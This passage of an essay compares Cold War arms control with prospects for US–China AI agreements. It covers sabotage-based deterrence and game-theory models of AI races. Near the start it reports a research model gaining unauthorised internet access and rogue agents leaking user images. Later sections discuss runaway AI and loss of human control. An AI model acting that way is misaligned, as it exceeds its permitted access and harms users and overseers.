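If a shared fright can help, the next thing to ask is whether AI has already provided one. The summer and autumn of 2026 brought several alarming incidents. OpenAI (2026), in *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A day before Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) appeared, the magazine had reported that rogue OpenAI agents leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. (Not every pause followed an accident. When Anthropic delayed training its next model that November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the decision.)

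OpenAI's pause began on the weekend when American and Chinese officials were discussing the incident channel in New York, but plans for talks predated the pause. Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue in May, and by July officials were planning a September meeting, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, had proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents the day before Trump arrived in Beijing. As with the hotline, the proposal came before the scare. The September incidents may have made the channel easier to approve, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

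Anthropic's Mythos is a better candidate for what restarted the talks. In May, a Chinese government-linked institute cited the model as a sign of how fast the risks were growing, and Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models from nonstate actors fits a fear that hackers would use something similar. Mythos was a demonstration of what a model could do, not an accident, and it frightened people in both countries without humiliating either government. It also came after a long gap in official talks between them. In September, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the gap had lasted more than two years while incidents with frontier AI, the most capable models, became more common.

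Neither president acted as if he had been through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. During the September summit, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is," which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed restrictions. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, but he had no recent scare to cite. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts in the article valued the working groups that came out of it.

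This is unsurprising, because OpenAI's accident differed from the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev personally had to decide within days whether to risk a war, and each knew that the other faced the same choice. OpenAI found its problem, judged how serious it was and tightened its controls on its own. Xi had no part in it, and Trump did not need China's help to deal with it. An outsider could reasonably see the episode either as a narrow escape or as proof that the precautions worked.

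A worse accident might be even harder to interpret. If an AI agent from one country damaged a power grid in the other, its developer might sincerely call it a malfunction, but to the victims it would look just like a cyberattack. Xiao has warned of this confusion, and according to a text from her Center for International Security and Strategy, the deep mistrust between the major powers makes it more likely. Such an accident could easily unfold like the U-2 incident of 1960, with a denial that nobody believes, followed by a leader who cannot risk looking weak. A working channel would be most valuable then, provided that the two governments had set it up beforehand and that someone on the receiving end was inclined to believe the message.

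The Chernobyl accident, which the Soviet Union tried to hide, led to a useful agreement. After the reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months later, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention that requires countries to give early notice of any nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. Both superpowers signed it. Radiation had made the accident impossible to conceal and easy to trace. An AI model that escapes from a laboratory might leave no such evidence, and the first government to learn of it could decide to keep quiet.

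## What the failures and the timing say about ideology

Soviet behavior in arms control changed a great deal between 1946 and the mid-1980s, even though Soviet doctrine about capitalism changed little. Moscow rejected some American proposals outright, signed several treaties and mostly kept them, and signed one that it then secretly violated on an enormous scale. Constant hostility can't explain such different outcomes. It may still have made all of them worse than they would have been between friendlier governments, and the treaties that worked aren't enough to show whether it did.

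### How each side justified dealing with the other

In *On peaceful coexistence*, an article for the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, Khrushchev (1959) compared the two blocs to neighbors who dislike each other but cannot move away. They could either find a way to get along or fight a war that would crush them both. He accused Western critics of "confusing the problems of ideological struggle with the question of relations between states." Under peaceful coexistence, governments would renounce force and stay out of each other's internal affairs, while the struggle between the systems, which he still expected communism to win, would go on. He also named a nuclear test ban as an agreement already within reach.

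George Kennan, the American diplomat who had devised the policy of containing Soviet power, replied in the next issue with *Peaceful Coexistence* (Kennan, 1960). He complained that no Cold War term had been used "more loosely, and at times unscrupulously" than "coexistence". He had reason to be suspicious, because Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising in Hungary only three years earlier, which was hard to reconcile with a promise of noninterference. But the test ban did not depend on that promise, so it could work even if Khrushchev was insincere.

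Kennedy (1963) gave the American justification in his June speech, *American University Commencement*. He called communism "profoundly repugnant" and blamed world tension mainly on communists' drive to impose their system on others. He quoted a Soviet military text that accused the United States of preparing to start wars. He called its claims baseless, then used it to warn Americans against forming an equally distorted picture of the other side.

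Kennedy's case for a treaty did not depend on the Soviet leaders improving. Both countries would be the first targets in a nuclear war, and both were spending huge sums on weapons. He argued that even the most hostile nations could be trusted to keep "only those treaty obligations, which are in their own interest." He admitted that no treaty could fully protect against deception, but thought a good enough one was less dangerous than an unlimited arms race. His argument also implies that a hostile government will break a treaty once it sees an advantage in doing so and little risk, as the Soviet Union later did with its promise on biological weapons.

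The two governments agreed to the test ban without first settling their political quarrels. Khrushchev wanted a nonaggression pact between the two alliances and mentioned freezing military budgets. But Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, reported that Khrushchev would go ahead with the test ban without one, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks.

### Moscow signs over Beijing's protest

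China was the Soviet Union's largest communist ally, and in 1957 Moscow had agreed to help it develop modern weapons. By China's account, the Soviet Union tore up that agreement in June 1959. Four years later the two countries' communist parties were quarreling in public. On July 14, 1963, the Central Committee of the CPSU (1963), the Soviet party's leadership, answered Chinese criticism in an open letter in *Pravda*. The test ban negotiations opened in Moscow the next day.

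On July 31 the Chinese government denounced the treaty as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world." Moscow cited the treaty as proof that peaceful coexistence worked, while Beijing accused the Soviet government of betraying its own people and the other socialist countries, according to a CIA survey of the exchange (1963). The Chinese foreign minister, Chen Yi, told a Pakistani diplomat on August 12 that China could not sign because the treaty was "targeted against us," according to a record published by the Wilson Center (1963).

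Chen had a point, because a ban on atmospheric tests most hindered a country that had not yet exploded its first bomb. Kennedy had told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear program or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

Moscow signed with its ideological enemy rather than listen to Beijing, its ideological ally, which was one of the losers. This counts against the idea that governments can make serious agreements only with governments that share their ideology.

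Ideology still contributed to the split, because the two communist governments disagreed over what communism required. *Peaceful Coexistence*, published by People's Daily and Red Flag in December 1963, complained that Soviet leaders credited coexistence with victories that peoples had won through revolutionary struggle. Mao's party believed that a communist who preferred treaties to revolution had abandoned communism.

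Less than nine years later, in February 1972, Nixon went to Beijing to meet Mao. China was by then the more radical of the two communist powers and still in the Cultural Revolution. Nixon and Mao both wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and neither had to change his opinion of the other's political system to get one.

### The Baruch Plan and Open Skies

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to a new UN commission, presented a plan for an international atomic authority. Any country that broke the rules would face punishment that no great power could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first outlaw and destroy atomic bombs and then work out the controls, with the great powers keeping their veto. The commission approved the American plan in December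 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Soviet leaders had an ideological reason to refuse, since they expected capitalist countries to hold a majority on the authority. But the terms would have troubled any government in their position. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its bomb program while the United States still had bombs. Even after giving them up, the United States would have known how to make more.

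Stalin's refusal to accept an American monopoly on the bomb hardly needs an ideological explanation, because America's allies would not accept one either. Britain was a democracy and a close ally, and its scientists had helped to build the wartime bomb. When Congress cut off atomic cooperation in 1946, the British government decided within months to make its own bomb, and France later did the same.

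At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Khrushchev told him that the proposal, which became known as Open Skies, was a spying scheme. The exchange would certainly have been unequal, because American society was already much more open than Soviet society.

A year later Eisenhower began sending U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union without permission. In 1972 Moscow promised not to interfere with satellites that photographed what Khrushchev had wanted to hide. By then the Soviet Union could no longer easily prevent the photography and had satellites of its own, so it gave up much less by agreeing than it would have in 1955. The Soviet system had not become noticeably gentler in the meantime, as the invasion of Czechoslovakia showed.

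### A germ program and a radar

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972, six weeks before the ABM Treaty. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Wasil and colleagues note that it has no formal inspection or verification process and relies on members to resolve suspicions by consulting one another. A country could also complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones.

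The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization founded in the early 1970s, worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and the program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but began to understand the scale of the program only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

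This is Dodge and Hochberg's best evidence, because Moscow did almost exactly what they expect Beijing to do. It signed a ban that the other side would obey and used the secrecy of its system to violate it. An elected government with a free press would have struggled to hide a program that large for so long.

The germ program also fits poorly with Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a state arms itself in order to bargain, so its rival always learns of a weapon that works. Moscow hid its biological weapons, so it could not threaten anyone with them. Presumably it wanted them for use in a war, and a state with that aim has more reason to cheat in secret than the model allows.

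The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. They let American congressmen visit in 1987, and in 1989 Foreign Minister Shevardnadze admitted that it violated the treaty. The political scientist George Perkovich treats the radar as a breach that Moscow corrected (Perkovich, in *No Losers*).

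The two violations make a good comparison because the same government signed both agreements within weeks of each other. Satellites exposed the radar before it could operate, whereas the germ program ran for more than fifteen years before outsiders grasped its size. The Soviet Union admitted the radar violation only six years after its discovery, under new leadership, so monitoring did not bring quick compliance. But it gave Washington time to protest and, if necessary, respond, which was roughly what the National Security Council had asked for in 1950.

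Democracies have not always supported better checks on biological weapons. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it worried about exposing companies' proprietary information. American officials faced the transparency–security trade-off again, this time with commercial secrets as well as military ones.

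Russia also cheated after communism ended. Perkovich writes that it broke the INF Treaty by deploying a prohibited missile. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. This suggests considering ideology separately from regime type. Russia no longer wanted to overthrow capitalism, but its government again faced little scrutiny at home. Perkovich thinks governments without competing parties, independent organizations or a free press may find cheating less risky than democracies do.

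### What happened to the arsenals

A government can comply with a treaty and still build thousands of weapons if the treaty permits them. The American totals below come from declassified government data, and the Soviet totals are rounded outside estimates. The last row uses Perkovich's figures.

| Year | Event | US warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | about 28,000 | about 4,000 |
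| 1967 | American peak | about 31,000 | about 8,000 |
| 1972 | ABM Treaty and SALT I | about 26,500 | about 14,000 |
| 1986 | Soviet peak | about 23,000 | about 40,000 |
| Mid-2020s | New START limits | about 4,000 | about 4,000 |

The Soviet stockpile grew by about 1,100 warheads a year from 1963 to 1972, and by almost 1,900 a year from 1972 to 1986. Michaela Dodge, who wrote the attack on AI arms control with Hochberg, stresses this growth in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), a longer study of arms control in general. She says that the Soviet Union took advantage of American restraint on missile defense to expand its arsenal. The numbers support her on the growth, but the growth was not cheating, because no treaty of the 1960s or 1970s limited the total number of warheads.

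The American nuclear stockpile shrank after 1967, before any treaty required cuts, mainly because the armed forces were retiring short-range and air-defense weapons. Meanwhile, the number of American warheads on long-range missiles rose. The treaties signed during the most hostile decades restricted testing, missile defenses and launchers, and the two sides made deep cuts in warheads only after Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. The superpowers' first 25 years of negotiation give no reason to expect that an early US–China agreement would shrink either country's arsenal.

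### Did peace have to come first?

Critics of arms control during the Cold War often argued that governments can get it only when their relations are so good that they don't need it. Keith Payne's foreword to Dodge's study quotes the strategist Colin Gray making the same point: "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" If Gray was right, the US–Soviet agreements are a poor precedent for Washington and Beijing, because the superpowers would have reached them only after their enmity had faded.

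The early dates don't fit this well. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to the test ban less than a year after nearly going to war over Cuba. When both governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, American troops in Vietnam were fighting an army with Soviet weapons. In May 1972, two weeks before he was due in Moscow, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main harbor, and American bombs damaged Soviet merchant ships, but Brezhnev still received him.

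Détente did bring some ideological restraint. ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* notes that Nixon and Brezhnev also signed a set of Basic Principles in Moscow, accepting each other's countries as legitimate and equal states. American officials cut back their criticism of Soviet human rights abuses, and Soviet officials toned down their attacks on the West. Nixon was a lifelong anti-communist, and Brezhnev had recently crushed the reformers in Prague. The two men changed how they talked about each other's systems but not, as far as anyone can tell, what they thought of them. A skeptic can fairly count this as an easing of hostility, but it was part of the same bargain as the treaties and did not come well before them.

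The INF Treaty, which advocates of cooperation often cite in answer to Gray, is weaker evidence than it looks. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983 and signed the treaty with Gorbachev in December 1987, but much had happened in between. When a reporter in Moscow asked Reagan in 1988 whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire, he said he had been talking about "another time, another era."

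However, the United States had set its terms for the treaty while it was still deeply hostile. Reagan proposed eliminating these missiles in November 1981 at the urging of Richard Perle, a hawkish Pentagon official. Perkovich suggests that Perle's motive was partly to win support in Congress for new weapons. To general surprise, the Soviet government accepted six years later, but only after it had become much less hostile itself, so the history partly supports Gray's argument.

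His rule should also work in reverse. If enmity prevents arms control, agreements should have multiplied once communism fell. For a while they did. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, entered into force in 1994 and brought large cuts. But START II never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, when Bush and Putin were getting along well. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 and the later Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights, in 2020.

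New START, the last surviving arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for inspections, regular data exchanges and a joint commission to settle disputes. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits informally for a year after the treaty expired. Trump called this a "good idea," but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty ended on February 5, 2026. In *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, Liang (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, objected that New START did not count Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and that he wanted the next agreement to address China's growing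 arsenal. Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did.

Neither complaint concerned Russia's political system. The two countries no longer disagreed about whether capitalism should exist, yet for the first time in more than thirty years they had no binding limits on their long-range nuclear weapons. War and shifts in military strength had been enough to end those limits. Russia, the autocracy of the two, had offered to extend them, though its offer would not have restored the inspections.

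A friendlier atmosphere has not produced new limits either. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Reagan and Gorbachev had endorsed the same view 41 years earlier. Trump spoke of "fantastic relationships built," but the three leaders announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. China still refuses to negotiate reductions with the other two because its arsenal is much smaller. Like the Soviet Union in the 1960s, it will not discuss limits before it has caught up.

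### What ideology does explain

*The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* (2005), by the political scientist Mark Haas, gives the fullest argument that ideology matters. Haas argues that leaders see a state as more threatening the further its ideology is from their own. They fear its beliefs will spread among their own people, assume it will eventually be an enemy whatever it does now, and misread its signals. Haas applies the argument to the end of the Cold War, when American leaders began to trust Gorbachev as he reformed the Soviet system at home.

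Britain's nuclear weapons support Haas's argument. They could have destroyed many American cities, but Washington never thought it needed a treaty to limit them. The United States feared Soviet missiles partly because of who controlled them, which an explanation based only on military strength would miss. The Sino-Soviet split fits his argument less well, although Haas can reply that Moscow and Beijing no longer agreed about what communism was.

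His argument explains why the superpowers were enemies better than it explains how they handled their hostility. *NSC 68* assumed the worst of Moscow because of Soviet ideology, and thirteen years later the two governments signed a treaty even though each still expected nearly as bad from the other. Exaggerated fear can also encourage an agreement, since a government that expects the worst from its rival has more to gain from a limit it can check.

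Gray's theory allows for fewer deals. In a passage that Dodge quotes, he wrote that the hostility that makes arms control desirable is "the very reason why arms control must fail." He thought arms control was either impossible or unimportant. Dodge adds that authoritarian governments ignore treaties when it suits them, while the United States obeys even the "spirit" of treaties. She also thinks elected leaders are slow to expose violations because they have staked their reputations on the agreement.

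Parts of this are persuasive. Enemies do refuse to limit the weapons they most want, and the arsenals kept growing after 1972. Dodge's point about elected leaders identifies a weakness, because a government that detects cheating still has to admit it and respond. She recommends attaching a team of critics to every negotiation and settling in advance how the United States would punish violations. Someone who favors a treaty with China could accept both.

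But Gray's rule is hard to test. If two enemies sign an agreement, a follower of Gray can say that it was unimportant or that they were no longer enemies. The ABM Treaty is hard to dismiss in either way, because the Pentagon wanted more defensive sites than the treaty allowed and the two countries were backing opposite sides in Vietnam. Dodge's contrast between lawful democracies and cheating autocracies is also incomplete. Perkovich writes that Russia tends to cheat and the United States tends to withdraw. When the first Trump administration left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

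Withdrawing is better than cheating, since the other side knows the agreement has ended and can respond. But the partner still loses an agreement it made concessions to get. An official in Beijing might worry less about American cheating than about the next American election leading to a withdrawal, much as an official in Washington worries about what China can hide.

Perkovich also rejects the idea that arms control must wait for better relations. He thinks each can help the other along, but Dodge lists this view as a fallacy. According to ChinaFile, détente brought forward Soviet thinkers who later advised Gorbachev, which gives Perkovich some support. But the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, after a decade of negotiations. Neither side can prove its case, because we can't know what relations would have been like without the treaties.

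Strategic interest explains more than ideology about which agreements the superpowers reached and when. The Soviet Union was a communist dictatorship when it rejected Open Skies and when it accepted satellites, and when it violated one 1972 agreement and tore down a radar to comply with another. The differences between cases were mostly in relative strength, the drawbacks of agreeing and the chance of getting caught. Regime type matters more for the form of agreements and how they fail. Soviet secrecy gave Moscow more to lose from inspections and made cheating easier where nobody could look. Ideology also helps to explain why the two countries needed arms control. Its effect on the number of agreements is harder to judge because there was no pair of nuclear superpowers with compatible beliefs for comparison.

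### The Chinese party and the limits of narrow deals

China today is in some ways an easier partner than Khrushchev's Soviet Union. It does not predict the imminent end of capitalism or arm revolutionary movements around the world, and it trades heavily with the United States. It also has its own doctrine for dealing with countries it dislikes, the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which include noninterference. China and India agreed on these principles in 1954, and they now appear in China's constitution. Although the Chinese Communist Party once denounced Khrushchev's version of peaceful coexistence, it can cite these principles to justify an agreement with Washington.

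The Chinese leadership's main ideological fear is losing power at home. Perkovich quotes the Foreign Ministry's charge that Washington has a "playbook to stage 'color revolutions,'" meaning popular uprisings against governments it opposes. Khrushchev similarly complained in 1959 about a congressional resolution calling for the "liberation" of countries under communist rule, including parts of the Soviet Union. He signed the test ban four years later, so this kind of resentment does not prevent an agreement.

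The fear bears more directly on AI than it did on missiles, because AI can spread forbidden information. A chatbot can tell a Chinese student about the Tiananmen Square massacre, for example. China's 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. When Chinese officials talk about safe AI, they may therefore also mean AI that is safe for the party. An American president could hardly sign a text that treated criticism of the Communist Party as a danger. The two governments would do better to name a specific danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, than to promise "safety" in general. The fear could also help negotiations, because a party anxious about losing control has reason to dislike AI that nobody can control.

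A ChinaFile article argues that a US–China détente would probably require each government to stop attacking the other's basic legitimacy and interfering in its politics. This would be hard for American politicians, who would be accused, as Nixon was, of abandoning dissidents. It might be harder for Xi, because détente gave Soviet reformers room to bring down their own system, and the article suggests that Beijing could resist détente for this reason.

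Dodge and Hochberg distrust China partly because, they argue, Beijing takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses state power to escape the obligations. This evidence is more relevant to AI than the Soviet missile record in one respect, since an AI agreement would also have to restrain companies. But a country that bends a trade rule usually gains money at its partner's expense, whereas one that lets a terrorist use its models to make a weapon may suffer too. By Kennedy's rule, countries should therefore comply better with an agreement to prevent such misuse than with trade rules.

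Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that anyone can adapt the two superpowers' model of arms control to three nuclear powers, the United States, Russia and China. It sees more promise in agreements on the military uses of AI, where the United States and China are clearly the two leaders. If that is right, AI might be an easier place to start than nuclear weapons, which would reverse the way the Cold War precedent is usually used.

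Robert Wright, a writer who wants an AI treaty with China, thinks the Cold War is a misleading guide for another reason. Some American hawks now accept that AI may require agreements with China, and they cite the Soviet treaties to show that such deals can coexist with deep hostility. *The coming US-China rapprochement*, from Wright's newsletter NonZero, argues that this "surgical collaboration" will not be enough. As AI advances, Wright expects the two countries to need increasingly detailed coordination, supported by close economic, scientific and cultural ties. These ties would produce "organic transparency," his term for what people in each country learn informally about the other by working together.

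The superpowers could rely on narrow deals because they were limiting a few large objects that satellites could count. If AI has nothing comparable to count, informal knowledge would matter more than it did in 1972. But decades of trade and scientific exchange with China have not prevented the present rivalry, and Dodge's list of fallacies includes the hope that economic openness leads to peace. Wright's position also supports Gray's on an important point. If an AI agreement can work only within a much closer relationship, the two governments would have to improve relations first, and the Soviet treaties would no longer show that enemies can cooperate without doing so.

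## Whether the US and China are mutually vulnerable in AI

When the superpowers agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972, each could already destroy the other and neither had a realistic way to end that vulnerability. Daley warns that AI may offer no comparable basis for restraint, because one country might turn a lead into a lasting monopoly. How far this is true depends on which danger the two governments have in mind. They could attack each other with AI, an AI that escaped human control could harm them both, and each might be able to sabotage the other's AI projects.

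### Attacking each other with AI

*Before parity*, a spring 2026 essay in China Books Review, cites an analyst who called Anthropic's Mythos the "atomic bomb" of cyberwarfare. Hackers in either country could use such a model to find unknown flaws in the software that runs the other's banks or power grid. The essay suggests that Chinese targets may be especially exposed because companies there designed their platforms to suit government surveillance. If each government expects retaliation for a serious attack, neither should want to attack first.

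Cyberattacks are a weaker deterrent than warheads because the attacker can't be sure how much damage they will do, the victim may not know whom to punish, and engineers can often repair the systems. Defenders can also use the same AI model as attackers to find and fix flaws first, so the balance may change with every new model. Some of the present restraint between the US and China may come from nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force.

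Fear of retaliation discourages governments from using AI as a weapon, but not from building better models. It may even encourage them to build better models, since a country that fears an attack will want the best model for its own defense.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Both governments have good reason to fear that war, but they could respond by handling crises more carefully without slowing their work on AI.

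### An accident that would harm both

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent named weaponization and runaway AI as two key risks for the leaders to discuss, according to *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion piece in Townhall.

An AI that escaped its developers' control could harm their own country first, whereas a country's nuclear missiles endangered its own people only if the enemy fired back. A government that expected such harm from AI should stop developing it without being threatened, even if its rival carried on. In principle, the danger could restrain governments more effectively than nuclear weapons did.

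The difficulty is convincing the US and China that they are mutually vulnerable. By 1963 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs and knew what they could do. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, let alone lost control of one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 15 percent. It bases this partly on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as permanent loss of human control. The paper acknowledges that such estimates are very uncertain. A government that wants to go ahead can choose a lower estimate, or decide that its own engineers are more careful than its rival's.

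Official documents give some reason to think the two governments worry about similar things. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company texts and found at least moderate agreement on every major risk it tracked except privacy. But the researchers collected the texts in April 2024, and President Trump has since revoked the Biden order that supplied much of the American material. Vice President Vance said in 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety."

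The mood in Washington had changed again by September 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' meeting. Roussel and colleagues expect such concern to keep growing, and cite open letters by researchers and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The letters and poll are evidence of what American scientists and voters think, but they provide very little evidence of what Xi believes.

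### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if either the US or China approached superintelligence, the other would threaten to wreck the project, and that this threat would discourage both from trying. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction." The possible methods range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers.

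Such threats are believable at present. Hendrycks and Khoja note that training the leading models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI laboratories also have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja would reserve the gravest threats for a project in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They consider this the most likely way for a country to leap ahead of everyone else, and a plausible way for it to lose control.

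Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishing an attack after it happens, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference, and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The difference makes sabotage more dangerous to rely on. A Cold War president could wait, because American submarines would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate. A president relying on sabotage would have to act on whatever spies had found so far, and might attack a project that posed no threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates the temptation to attack early, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce it.

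Sabotage may also be too mild a punishment to deter a country from pursuing its AI program. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that the country would lose its program whether a rival sabotaged it or it stopped voluntarily, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that tried would have to spend heavily to protect its project against attack and could expect the other side to escalate.

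*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that large AI projects are likely to improve their security, and that once spies and hackers can no longer get in, only the threat of missile strikes will remain. The ABM Treaty dealt with a similar problem by limiting defenses. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that it looks like a drastic escalation. Governments would find this harder to accept than a limit on interceptors, because laboratories need much the same security to stop criminals from stealing their models.

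### When winning is worth the risk

In 1972, neither superpower expected to escape its vulnerability to nuclear attack soon. But if AI could bring lasting dominance, the leading country might prefer to risk a disaster than to stop developing it.

In an invented example, two equally advanced countries each choose whether to pace their AI development or to race. Each would lose 100 points in a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is zero if both pace, 10 percent if one races, and 15 percent if both race. The winner of a race gains a prize and the loser loses the same amount. A country that races alone wins, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. The table gives the average result for one of the countries.

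| Prize | Both pace | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −8 | −12 | −15 | Pace, whatever the rival does |
| 7 | 0 | −3 | −17 | −15 | Pace if the rival paces, otherwise race |
| 40 | 0 | +30 | −50 | −15 | Race, whatever the rival does |

When the prize is 2, racing alone brings 2 points and a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, for an average of −8. Fear of the catastrophe is enough to hold both countries back without a treaty. Once the prize exceeds 5, a country should race if it expects its rival to race, and above 10 it should race even if its rival paces.

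In general, let *W* be the prize, *C* the cost of a catastrophe, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ its probability when one country races and when both do. Then racing is the better choice

- against a rival that paces, if *W* > *q*₁*C*;
- against a rival that races, if *W* > (*q*₂ − *q*₁)*C*.

Even with a prize of 40, both countries do better if they pace, which gives each 0, than if they race, which gives each −15. A treaty could help them if each could check on the other. But if one country is far enough ahead to have a 90 percent chance of winning when both race, its average result from racing is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 40 − 15, or +17. It would then prefer racing to a treaty that everyone obeys, so better inspections wouldn't persuade it to sign. With these numbers, the leader has no reason to sign once the prize exceeds about 19.

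Adding sabotage to the example supports Rehman's objection. If the rival has an 80 percent chance of stopping the project before it succeeds or goes wrong, racing alone for a prize of 40 is still worth 0.2 × 30, or 6 points. The threat deters only if sabotage also harms the racing country in other ways, such as by ruining its data centers or starting a wider conflict. In this example, that harm would have to exceed 7.5 points.

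Roussel and colleagues reach similar conclusions with a fuller model. They find that countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. With a wider gap, the leader may be frightened enough to want a pause and confident enough to risk one, but the country behind may then race to overtake it. This is almost the reverse of the Cold War pattern, in which Moscow negotiated seriously only after catching up. Neither side could win once their missile forces were equal, whereas two countries nearly level in AI may both have a chance of winning. More encouragingly, the model also suggests that countries have more reason to pause when they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence.

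Tan (2025) is more pessimistic in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The paper models a race already under way, in which each country assumes the other will continue. A catastrophe would harm both countries whoever caused it, so the harm lowers the payoffs for finishing first and second by the same amount and cancels out when a country decides whether to go first. The same is true in the invented example if a second racer adds no danger, so that *q*₂ equals *q*₁. A country that expects its rival to race should then race too for any prize, however terrible the catastrophe.

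Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries choose before the race begins and restraint can last if the expected harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also consider mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. The models differ mainly in whether a government can still imagine its rival stopping. Tan suggests sharing the winner's gains to make victory less valuable, and making developers liable for the harm they cause. Beijing would have to believe that the United States would keep a promise to share its gains after winning, when nobody could enforce it.

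All of this depends on how large the prize is. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that there are several contests, over models, chips, technical standards and robots, and that each country could lead in some of them. If so, the prize is modest and the top row of the table is closer to the truth. Hendrycks and Khoja think self-improving AI could put one country far ahead before others could react. Nobody has settled this, and leaders will act on what they believe. The US government titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the AI Race."

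### The balance at the end of 2026

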